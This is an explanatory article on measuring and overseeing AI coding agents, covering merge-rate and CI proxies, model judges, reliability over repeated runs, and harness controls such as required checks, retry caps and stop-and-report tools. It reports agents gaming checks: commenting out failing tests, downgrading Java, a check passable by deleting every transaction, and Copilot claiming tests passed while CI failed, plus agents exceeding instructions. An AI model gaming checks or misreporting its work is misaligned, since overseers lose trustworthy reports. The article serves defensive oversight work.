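Teams can compare groups with a Cox model, which gives a hazard ratio. This is the rate at which an event happens in one group divided by the rate in another, among cases where it hasn't happened yet. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.785 for merges of bot-written pull requests that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed, compared with those it hadn't. Among pull requests still open at any given moment, the ones Copilot had reviewed were merging at a 21.5% lower rate. The difference in how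 many eventually merged may not be 21.5%, and the ratio can't be used to tell whether the rest were stuck or on their way to rejection.

Raw percentages can be misleading. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 open-source repositories for a year. By the end, 75.8% of the agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of the humans' lines. But the agents' lines were newer on average and came from a different mix of repositories and files. After adjusting for these factors, Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how fast the lines changed (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.45).

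The choice of method can determine the result. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways. When they compared code by the agent Devin with human code across repositories and treated every line as independent, they found that Devin's code was modified sooner in 15 of 22 analyses. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, they found this in only 3 of the 22, no more than with shuffled labels. A team should therefore settle on its method, like its rule for cheating, before it looks at the results.

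### What the usual proxies miss

| Proxy | Which stalls it misses | Which silent errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate | Runs that never opened a pull request, and the difference between a stall and a rejection | All of them, because each one counts as a success |
| Green CI | Runs that got stuck before CI started | False passes, and merges where no check ran |
| Revert rate | All of them | Errors nobody has noticed, and those that someone repaired without a revert |
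| Later fixes to the same files | All of them | Errors nobody has noticed, and those repaired in other files |
| A model that judges pull requests | Runs that never opened a pull request | Faults that the pull request's text, code and tests don't reveal |

**Merge rate.** The gap in merge rates between Devin and Codex is not a gap in correct code, because their pull requests were rejected for different reasons. In Peralta and colleagues' data, reviewers had rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's. The researchers read a sample of the rejections and found a clear agent failure in 24% of Devin's and 48% of Codex's. Multiplying the figures gives a clear failure in about 11% of all Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's. This doesn't show that Devin is better, because the samples are small and about a third of the rejections had no visible reason.

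**Green CI.** People often accept agents' changes without a clean CI result. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) looked at the checks on 6,819 accepted agent pull requests in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* They ranked developers by the share of the project's pull requests each had written or reviewed, and called the top fifth "core" and the rest "peripheral".

| CI result at the time of the merge | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
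|---|---|---|
| Success | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Failure | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| No check ran | 11.2% | 19.1% |

The remaining 21% and 18% fall into none of these groups. Nearly one in five accepted pull requests across both kinds of developer had no checks. A dashboard that shows green whenever nothing has failed would count them as passes.

A reviewer may know that a check has failed and merge the change anyway. In one case in Microsoft's Fluent UI project, Copilot reported that all tests were now passing while CI was still failing. The developer noticed and sent the change back several times, then accepted it with two integration checks still failing, so any fault in it would count as a visible failure.

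**Revert rate.** The share of reverts can stay flat while a company's whole review process changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, starting in June 2025. The data include 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026, by which time output per developer had nearly doubled.

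| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merge rate | | Essentially flat |
| Share of pull requests that are reverts | | Slightly lower |

Management would have concluded from the merge and revert rates that nothing had changed. That could be true, since AI tools may have written code as sound as the developers' own, and automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. But the revert rate is weak evidence of this for three reasons.

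The share of pull requests that are reverts can fall even as the number of reverts rises, if total output grows faster. He et al. estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth.

Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were reading the code. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged more pull requests without review, by about 6% for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share merged that way. This is only an association, but it is a reason to audit more when human review falls.

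The company's figures count pull requests that are themselves reverts, but don't show whose change each one undid. AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but that doesn't measure how often AI-labelled changes were reverted, so the log should link every revert to the change it corrects.

He and colleagues find no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures do not cover defects, incidents or maintainability. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall. Without data on individual bugs, it is unclear whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

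Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. Xia and Miller found that bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines (95% interval 5% to 112%). By 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the humans'. The difference in reverts was similar in size but far too uncertain to be significant, so a team that tracked only reverts would probably have missed the problem. The bug-fix result isn't settled either, because when Rahman and colleagues repeated the design on their own data, the answer depended on how they identified fixes.

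Counting later fixes to the files a merge changed catches more errors than counting reverts, but it also includes many unrelated changes. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, 22.9% of agent merges were followed within 30 days by a pull request that was labelled as a fix and touched the same files. After people and a model checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change, the figure fell to 4.5%. A dashboard showing the first figure would therefore overstate the problem about fivefold. The second figure still misses every error that nobody found within 30 days.

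### Using a model to judge changes

Audits take time, but letting a model judge every change can go very badly, as VeeReview shows. Dautovi and Wu's tool reads a pull request and assesses whether it contains evidence that somebody checked the work. It pairs four kinds of work with checks: requirements with acceptance evidence, system behaviour with system tests, interfaces with integration tests, and the logic of individual modules with unit tests. Each pair is "matched" if the pull request shows both the work and the check, "build-only" if it shows only the work, and "verify-only" if it shows only the check. The tool can also mark a pair as not applicable, or as unverified when the model cites evidence that isn't there.

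A language model, Qwen3 32B, judges the first three pairs. A fixed rule decides the fourth based on which files changed and whether a related test exists.

Dautovi and Wu compared 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories. Measured with the tool, agents left less work unchecked than people did on all four pairs, although Dautovi and Wu had expected them to leave more. Agents had a matched check 16 to 18 percentage points more often than people on the three pairs classified with the model, and 6 points more often on the pair decided by rule.

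Presentation may explain part of the gap. Agents linked their pull requests to an issue in 29.7% of cases, compared with 11.6% for people, and agents also included tests more often. After adjusting for these habits and for size, the gap fell to between 7 and 11 points on the model-judged pairs and disappeared on the rule-decided pair. A model that favors tidy descriptions could also favor a wrong change that is well described.

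The tool also failed its acceptance test. Dautovi and Wu had required at least 80% agreement with human labels on every pair, but agreement ranged from 4% to 60%. When they ran the tool three times on the same 19 pull requests, the state differed in 25% of the comparisons between runs. Its explanations were also unreliable. Of its 77 statements that a pull request added no test, 21 were about pull requests that contained a test file.

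The two human raters barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.154), so the model's low agreement with them doesn't show that the model was wrong and the people were right. The question may be too vague. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether a later pull request fixed what an earlier one had introduced. Their two annotators reached a kappa of 0.77, and their model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 0.78 with a human. A team should therefore check whether two engineers agree on the answer before it asks a model.

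Even a good judge makes mistakes, but the team can correct for some of them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 54 of 60 fixes the judge identified were real, a precision of 90%. The judge had identified 189 merges with a fix, and people had confirmed another 14. Counting only 90% of the 189, plus the 14, gives 184 out of 4,505, so the rate falls from 4.5% to 4.1%. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the fixes that the judge missed.

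To find out what a judge misses, a team needs to test it on enough wrong changes. In Jarmak's example, 100 randomly chosen items contain only 2 defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A set with many known errors is a better test. The team can then use the judge to choose the risky group for the audit. People would examine most of the changes it flags and a random sample of the rest, and the reweighted total number of wrong changes would be unbiased even if the judge is poor.

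### Reliability across repeated runs

All the measures so far describe one run per task, so they can't show whether the same request would succeed again. Several frameworks published in 2026 run each task many times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three kinds of consistency: whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps, and uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that always gets the same outcome can still be hard to supervise if its cost varies tenfold.

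A common measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. The estimate from n attempts is the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 attempts. Only one of the 45 possible groups of 8 contains only successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%.

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass^8, the chance of eight successes in a row, is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. An estimate from ten attempts is right on average but varies widely because k is so close to n. Nine successes give an estimate of 20%, and ten give 100%. A team that can run only ten attempts per task will get a steadier estimate by measuring pass^2 or pass^3.

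*ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that attempts are often not independent, so estimating pass^k by raising the success rate to the power of k can mislead. Using a success rate averaged over different tasks also misleads. If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, its average success rate and average pass^4 are both 50%. An agent that solves each task half the time has the same success rate but a pass^4 of about 6%.

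*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those the agent solves every time, sometimes or never. It uses McNemar's test to check whether a change of settings alters which tasks the agent solves every time, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, also paired, to compare the number of successes per task. A retry may help with a task the agent sometimes solves, but a task it never solves probably needs different feedback or help from a person.

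In a live repository, a team can check whether an update has made the agent less reliable by replaying about 30 recent tasks that already have an independent verdict. It restores each task's starting commit and runs the agent five times with the production harness, then repeats the set whenever the model, harness or CI setup changes. These replays complement paired experiments on feedback because they show a loss of reliability before the audits could.

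The runs should get the usual six labels, because an agent can be consistently wrong. In Mehta's study, all five of GPT-5's patches were wrong on 19 tasks. A useful variant of pass^k counts an attempt as acceptable if it ends in a correct change or a justified, reported stop. An agent that solves a task three times in five and makes a justified, reported stop the other two times would score 100% on this variant, but not if those two attempts ended in silent errors.

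*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends keeping such measures separate and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. For coding agents, a single combined score could hide a rise in silent errors if stalls fell at the same time.

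## Designing checks and stopping rules

A check or stopping rule that reduces one kind of failure can increase another. For example, an agent that must pass a test before it finishes will deliver fewer wrong changes, but it may get stuck on a test that can't pass. The table lists six controls in the order a team would usually build them.

| Control | What it reduces | What it can increase |
|---|---|---|
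| Fast local checks | Stalls, because the agent finds simple mistakes before it has to wait for CI | Silent errors, if the agent treats a clean result as proof that the change works |
| A required check before the pull request opens | Silent errors | Stalls, if the check can't pass, and tampering with the check |
| A way to wait for CI and resume | Stalls after a push, and errors that only CI can reveal | Stalls, if the result never arrives |
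| A cap on retries | Endless loops, and wrong changes that pass by luck | Unfinished tasks that one more attempt would have completed |
| A stop-and-report tool | Stalls and silent errors | Unnecessary stops |
| A named person who receives the report | Stalls | Silent errors, if that person has too much to read |

### Fast local checks

The payments company Stripe runs coding agents that work unsupervised. Stripe's *Minions* describes the first check as a program that selects relevant lint rules at each push and runs them in under five seconds. Stripe builds each run from steps that call the model, such as implementing the task, and steps that only execute ordinary code, such as linting and pushing, so the agent doesn't decide whether to lint. Each week, Stripe's engineers merge more than 1,300 human-reviewed pull requests that contain no human-written code.

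Spotify gives its background agent a single verification tool. The harness chooses which checks to run based on the contents of the repository, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to build each component. For example, the harness runs the Maven checks if the top folder contains a pom.xml file, which configures the Java build tool Maven. To save space in the context window, many of the checks use text patterns to pick out the most relevant error messages and return only a very short message on success.

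Both of Spotify's shortcuts could produce a false pass if a team copied them carelessly. Searching only the top folder for pom.xml would find nothing to run in a monorepo that keeps the file in a subfolder, and using a text pattern to find errors can miss one with unfamiliar wording. A harness should therefore judge success by each command's exit code and report a pass only if at least one check ran on the changed files.

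Fast checks also cover little. In the earlier timeout example, a linter wouldn't notice that the billing service still used the old value.

### A required check before the pull request

Spotify's agent can call the checks at any time, but they must run before a pull request. Spotify triggers this required run with a stop hook in Claude Code, a script that runs when the agent tries to finish.

A required check gives the agent a reason to pass it by any available means. According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify engineers, early agents commented out failing tests or downgraded Java to make builds pass. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness that looks for such tampering after every turn and refuses to run the check if the agent has altered the check's code or added a configuration file that could change which tests run.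 Coding agents often have to write new tests, so a team can't lock the whole test folder. It can lock the existing tests and the test configuration, and ask a person to approve any task that has to change them.

An agent can also get stuck because the code was already broken when it started. ZenML, which keeps a database of summaries of AI systems in production, reports that Spotify wasted significant time investigating failures in codebases whose checks had never passed. Spotify's solution was to run the checks before the agent changes anything. If they fail, the harness can report the problem and skip the task.

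A required check needs a third result besides pass and fail, for when the check itself is broken. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow "unable to judge" only if the harness called the check wrongly or one of the check's own files is missing. If the agent's work is empty or unreadable, the check must reject it. The agent can try again after a rejection, but only a person can repair a broken check. In one of their tests, the checks returned "unable to judge" for 84 of 233 altered pieces of work and should have given a verdict on all 84. The error rate looked perfect because its calculation left those cases out.

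### Planting faults to test a check

Some checks pass even when the agent has delivered nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues found many of these in their own catalogue of 69 automated tasks, after the checks had passed review and shipped. In one task, an agent had to repair a set of accounts. The check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, because debits and credits would both be zero and no transaction would lack a category. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but nothing enforced that.

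Another check, meant to catch invented legal citations, used a search pattern built from a list of known law reports. When given an invented case from a report that wasn't on the list, it found no citations to check, so it flagged nothing.

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute all 47 defects they count to this pattern, in which a check passes because the thing it should examine is absent, but their breakdown is more mixed. In 20 cases a check accepted faulty work, and in another 14 it still did so after a partial repair. In 2 it rejected correct work, and in 11 it gave an inconclusive result when it should have rejected the work. So 34 of the 47 defects could let a wrong result through. The pattern also appeared in 14 of the team's own tests, whose assertions all depended on a list that might be empty. Three of these tests guarded security rules for the software's tools and still passed when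 there were no tools.

A team can find such checks by planting faults:

1. Start with a version of the code that passes the check.
2. Delete what the agent was supposed to produce. The check should fail.
3. Restore it, then keep the structure but remove the content, for example by emptying the body of every function. The check should fail again.
4. Plant a plausible mistake, such as leaving the billing timeout at 30. Someone who knows the requirement but hasn't read the check should choose it, because the check's author will tend to think of faults that the check already covers.
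5. Make a harmless edit, such as reformatting the file. The check should pass.
6. Decide whether each version is right or wrong before running the check, and count missed faults and false alarms separately.

In the timeout example, only the integration test would fail in step 4.

A model can plant the mistake instead of a person. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave five coding agents the stated purpose of a task and a finished solution, but not the check, and asked them for versions that met the letter of the requirement but defeated its intent. The 38 versions exposed 16 defects. One version kept the heading of a required contract clause but negated the text underneath. Another included a test with no assertion.

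A check that catches every planted fault may still miss faults of a different kind. After the repairs, the team's checks caught all 171 faults that a program had planted. The team then left the checks unchanged and planted 60 faults of a new kind, which kept the structure but removed the content. The checks missed 14 of them (23.3%, 95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%). Three of the 14 misses were in checks that required section headings but no text beneath them, a flaw the team had already repaired in a fourth check.

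Planted faults need their own review. The new set first seemed to show 21 misses in 67 attempts, but seven of those misses came from wrong labels. For example, one task required tests without fixed delays, and the planted fault emptied every test, which met the requirement by removing the delays.

This method also can't find faults in the setup a check depends on. In one of the team's own tests, a stand-in for the installer accepted a command that many real systems reject, so the test passed while the software failed on those systems. The mock payment server in the timeout example has the same weakness. A stand-in should be at least as slow and as strict as the real service.

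### Adding a model as judge or reviewer

Tests rarely detect unrequested changes. Spotify's agents sometimes refactored code or disabled flaky tests without being asked, so Spotify added a model as a judge. After the other checks finish, the judge receives the original prompt and the diff (the lines the agent changed). Across thousands of sessions, it vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected course in half of the vetoed sessions, leaving about one in eight of all sessions uncorrected.

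Spotify had not evaluated the judge when it published these figures, so they don't show how many of the vetoes were justified. Some of the recoveries may also be cases where the agent removed a necessary edit to satisfy the judge.

Later accounts suggest that the judge was useful at first and then became a hindrance. InfoQ reports that it was too rigid and blocked valid changes, and that Spotify replaced it with verification steps in the prompt as models improved. According to ZenML's summary of a Spotify talk, the judge had originally raised the success rate from 20–30% to about 80%. That increase is hard to reconcile with a veto rate of a quarter. If 30% of sessions had been right without the judge, every veto had been correct, and half of the vetoed sessions had then produced a right change, only about 49% of the delivered changes would have been right. The 80% figure probably comes from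 a different period, uses a different measure, or includes the effect of other improvements.

Whether a judge is safe to add depends on how the harness combines it with the other checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a change must pass both an ordinary check and a judge, the judge can't let through anything the ordinary check would reject. It can only block more changes, whether right or wrong. If passing either one is enough, the judge can let through changes that the check rejects. The proof applies to a fixed set of changes. In a loop, an unjustified veto may lead the agent to rewrite a correct change, and the new version could be wrong and still pass.

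A judge or reviewer adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the agent or the other reviewers. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of wrong changes. If their mistakes are independent, 4% get past both. If the second reviewer misses everything the first misses, 20% still get through, and people may trust those changes more because they have had two reviews.

Reviewers that start from the same account of the task tend to make the same mistake. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the agents that build the commercial design product MewDesign, lists this as a recurring failure. The paper is unrelated to Anthropic's page of the same title. Telling a model that it is now the reviewer gives it no new evidence, so a reviewer with the author's premise and context may simply restate the author's conclusion, as the reviewer with the incomplete plan did in Bai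 and colleagues' study.

*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that critiques its own output inherits the biases that caused the error, so it limits what each model sees. One model reviews a file and can search the rest of the repository. Another sees the comments and the diff, but not the first model's search results. It removes comments that the diff contradicts and can't add new ones.

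The test used 200 real pull requests with 1,505 expert-confirmed problems. The system's best F1 score, which combines the share of problems found with the share of comments that were right, was 25.1%, compared with 11.6% for the same model in Claude Code. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. Even 25.1% is too low for a team to use the system as its only reviewer.

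A reviewer of an agent's change should get the user's original request, the diff and the raw test output. It should see the agent's plan and closing message only after recording its own findings. The reviewer also needs the project's own rules, which the outside checker in *Fixed or Deleted?* had, because a reviewer that relies on the request alone will probably miss any rule the request omits.

### Waiting for CI and resuming

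By March 2026, Spotify's agent had switched from opening a pull request as soon as its local checks passed to pushing a branch first. A separate service then starts the builds, and the pull request opens only after they have all passed. Spotify separated the agent from the checks after running into missing credentials and iOS builds that couldn't run on Linux. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) confirms that the agent can now run CI builds on several operating systems.

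An agent that waits for CI needs a deadline. Before the agent's turn ends, the harness should record the check, the commit, the deadline, and whom to notify if no result arrives by then. If this record exists only in the agent's conversation and the session is lost, the change will stall indefinitely.

A result has to come from the version of the code being checked. In Pang and colleagues' system, each piece of evidence records a claim, the exact version of the code, the source of the verdict, the result and the time. A task can close only when every required claim has a passing result for the current commit. A new commit cancels earlier results and approvals. If evidence is missing or out of date, the agent must stop and record the reason.

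In one case, a change had passed its tests when a review produced a new commit at 14:59. The system cancelled the old approval and evidence, and a replacement change was ready two minutes later. At 15:56, the review agent found that the CI results were for an earlier state of the target branch, so it stopped even though the checks had passed.

Such strict rules also cause delays. Earlier in the same case, someone approved the plan at 05:59, but the system accepted only an exact phrase and the reply contained extra words. Work could not start until an exact reply came at 08:03. Those two hours were almost a quarter of the nine hours between the plan and the verified test release. A rule like this can cause a stall if the system doesn't tell the person that the approval failed.

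The evidence for this design is thin. Five pull requests reached the stage where an approval applies to one exact commit. Three went on to a test release and two stopped. The system's main designer carried out the audit, and there was no comparison with a simpler system.

The rule also needs adjusting for a busy monorepo. If CI takes 12 minutes and somebody merges a change every five, a result that must match the latest main branch will always be out of date. It is more practical to tie the agent's results to its own commit and let a merge queue, such as Uber's, test that commit together with other people's changes.

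Each claim also needs its own evidence. The MewDesign team once saw a server accept a deployment request before the running software had changed. Its agents now must confirm which version is running and whether it is healthy.

### A cap on retries

Stripe allows its coding agent at most two rounds of CI. After the first, the harness applies any automatic fixes for the failed tests and sends the other failures back to the agent for one more attempt. After the second, the branch goes back to the person responsible for the run. Stripe says it set this limit because each round uses time, computing power and tokens, and further rounds bring diminishing returns. It gives no figures, but a team can set its own cap by using its logs to count how many failures each extra attempt fixes.

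A cap on attempts can also reduce silent errors, because repeated attempts give a wrong change more chances to pass. If an agent can't solve a task and each wrong attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing the check, the chance that a wrong change has passed is 19% after two attempts and 41% after five.

The cap has to cover the whole run. If a testing step can send work back to a coding step, and each return resets the number of attempts, the two can continue forever without either exceeding its own limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this with a single limit, R, on the number of returns in the run. The total number of attempts is then at most:

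(R + 1) × the sum of the attempts allowed at each step

With three steps, three attempts at each and one return, the run can't exceed 2 × 9 = 18 attempts. The harness can also stop the run sooner when the agent's attempts change nothing. With a cap of ten attempts and a limit of three without progress, a run that never made progress ended after three.

An attempt should count only if the agent was able to work. In one of the team's experiments, an agent used up its four attempts on every task, while three others succeeded the first time. The harness hadn't given the agent permission to write files, and the agent treated a different folder as its workspace. Anyone who looked only at the number of attempts would have blamed the model.

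### A way to stop, and someone to tell

A run that reaches its cap and ends without an explanation is still a stall. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore reserve part of each run's budget for a written handoff, so that even a run that reaches its cap leaves a report. A stop-and-report tool lets the agent end the run earlier. Matter's experiments showed that such a tool can also reduce fabrication when paired with a clear rule.

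Agents may ask for help when they don't need it. The harness can catch some of these requests by testing the reported obstacle before contacting anyone. For example, if the agent reports that it can't reach a package server, the harness can try the same request and resume the run if the request succeeds.

At Stripe, the person responsible for the run receives the unfinished branch. A migration across hundreds of components may need a different recipient for each one. Spotify's agents can look up who owns a component and message that team.

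The people who receive these reports usually also have changes to review. Spotify now has 76% more pull requests to review, and its engineers call review the new bottleneck. One response is to let the people who run a migration approve its pull requests themselves. That saves time but could let through more silent errors, because nobody else has to check the work. Unnecessary stops also take up reviewers' time. In the earlier example of 400 runs a month, 50 reported stops at half an hour each would take 25 hours, including five on stops where the agent didn't need help.

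### When should an agent stop?

Suppose that an agent has finished a change but can't run the test that matters. Let q be the chance that the unchecked change is wrong, L the cost of an error that escapes, and S the cost of stopping. If the agent delivers, the expected cost is qL. If it stops, the cost is S. It should therefore stop when:

qL > S, or equivalently q > S/L

If stopping takes up half an hour of someone's time and an escaped error takes up ten hours, an agent should stop when more than 0.5 ÷ 10 = 5% of its unchecked changes are wrong.

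This assumes that the person who takes over finds every error and that nothing else would have caught them. If the person finds only half of the errors, stopping saves half as much and the threshold rises to 10%. If a later test reliably runs before the merge and catches 80% of errors with little effort, only a fifth escape and the threshold rises to 25%.

Often the agent can also wait for a check. Suppose q is 10%, the agent has to wait six minutes (0.1 hours) for the integration test, and the test catches 80% of errors. The agent stops if the test fails.

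| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Deliver without the test | 0.1 × 10 = 1 hour |
| Stop now | 0.5 hours |
| Wait for the test | 0.1 + (0.02 × 10) + (0.08 × 0.5) = 0.34 hours |

Planted faults give an estimate of how many errors a test catches. If 100 of 1,000 unchecked changes were wrong and the integration test caught 80 of them, 20 of the 920 changes that passed would be wrong, or 2.2%, which is below the threshold. If the mock tests caught only 10 of the 100, then 90 of the 990 changes that passed would be wrong, or 9.1%, so the agent should still stop after passing the mock tests.

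The hardest number to estimate is q. The agent's own confidence is a poor guide because agents often report success on work that is wrong. An audit of accepted changes gives a better estimate, but usually with a wide range. In the earlier example, the range was 4.7% to 20.1%, with the 5% threshold just inside it. The audit also covers all accepted changes, whereas q concerns only those without a relevant check. These may involve older or more complicated code, where errors are more common.

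How precisely a team needs to know q depends on how much damage an error would do. The last column below shows how many unchecked changes a team would have to audit, without finding any errors, to be 95% confident that q is below the threshold.

| Cost of an escaped error | Threshold, if stopping costs half an hour | Audits needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 5 |
| 10 hours | 5% | About 60 |
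| 100 hours | 0.5% | About 600 |

Few teams could audit 600 unchecked changes of one kind before the next model update made the result outdated. For code that handles payments or permissions, it is simpler to require the check every time and have the agent stop if it can't run it. For an internal script whose errors take an hour to repair, the agent can usually deliver the change and state what it didn't test. Measuring q is most useful for code between these extremes.

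If the agent always stops when a check is missing, the team will no longer see how its unchecked changes would have turned out. The person who receives each report should therefore record whether the agent's draft was already correct. If nearly all the drafts are correct, the agent is stopping too often.
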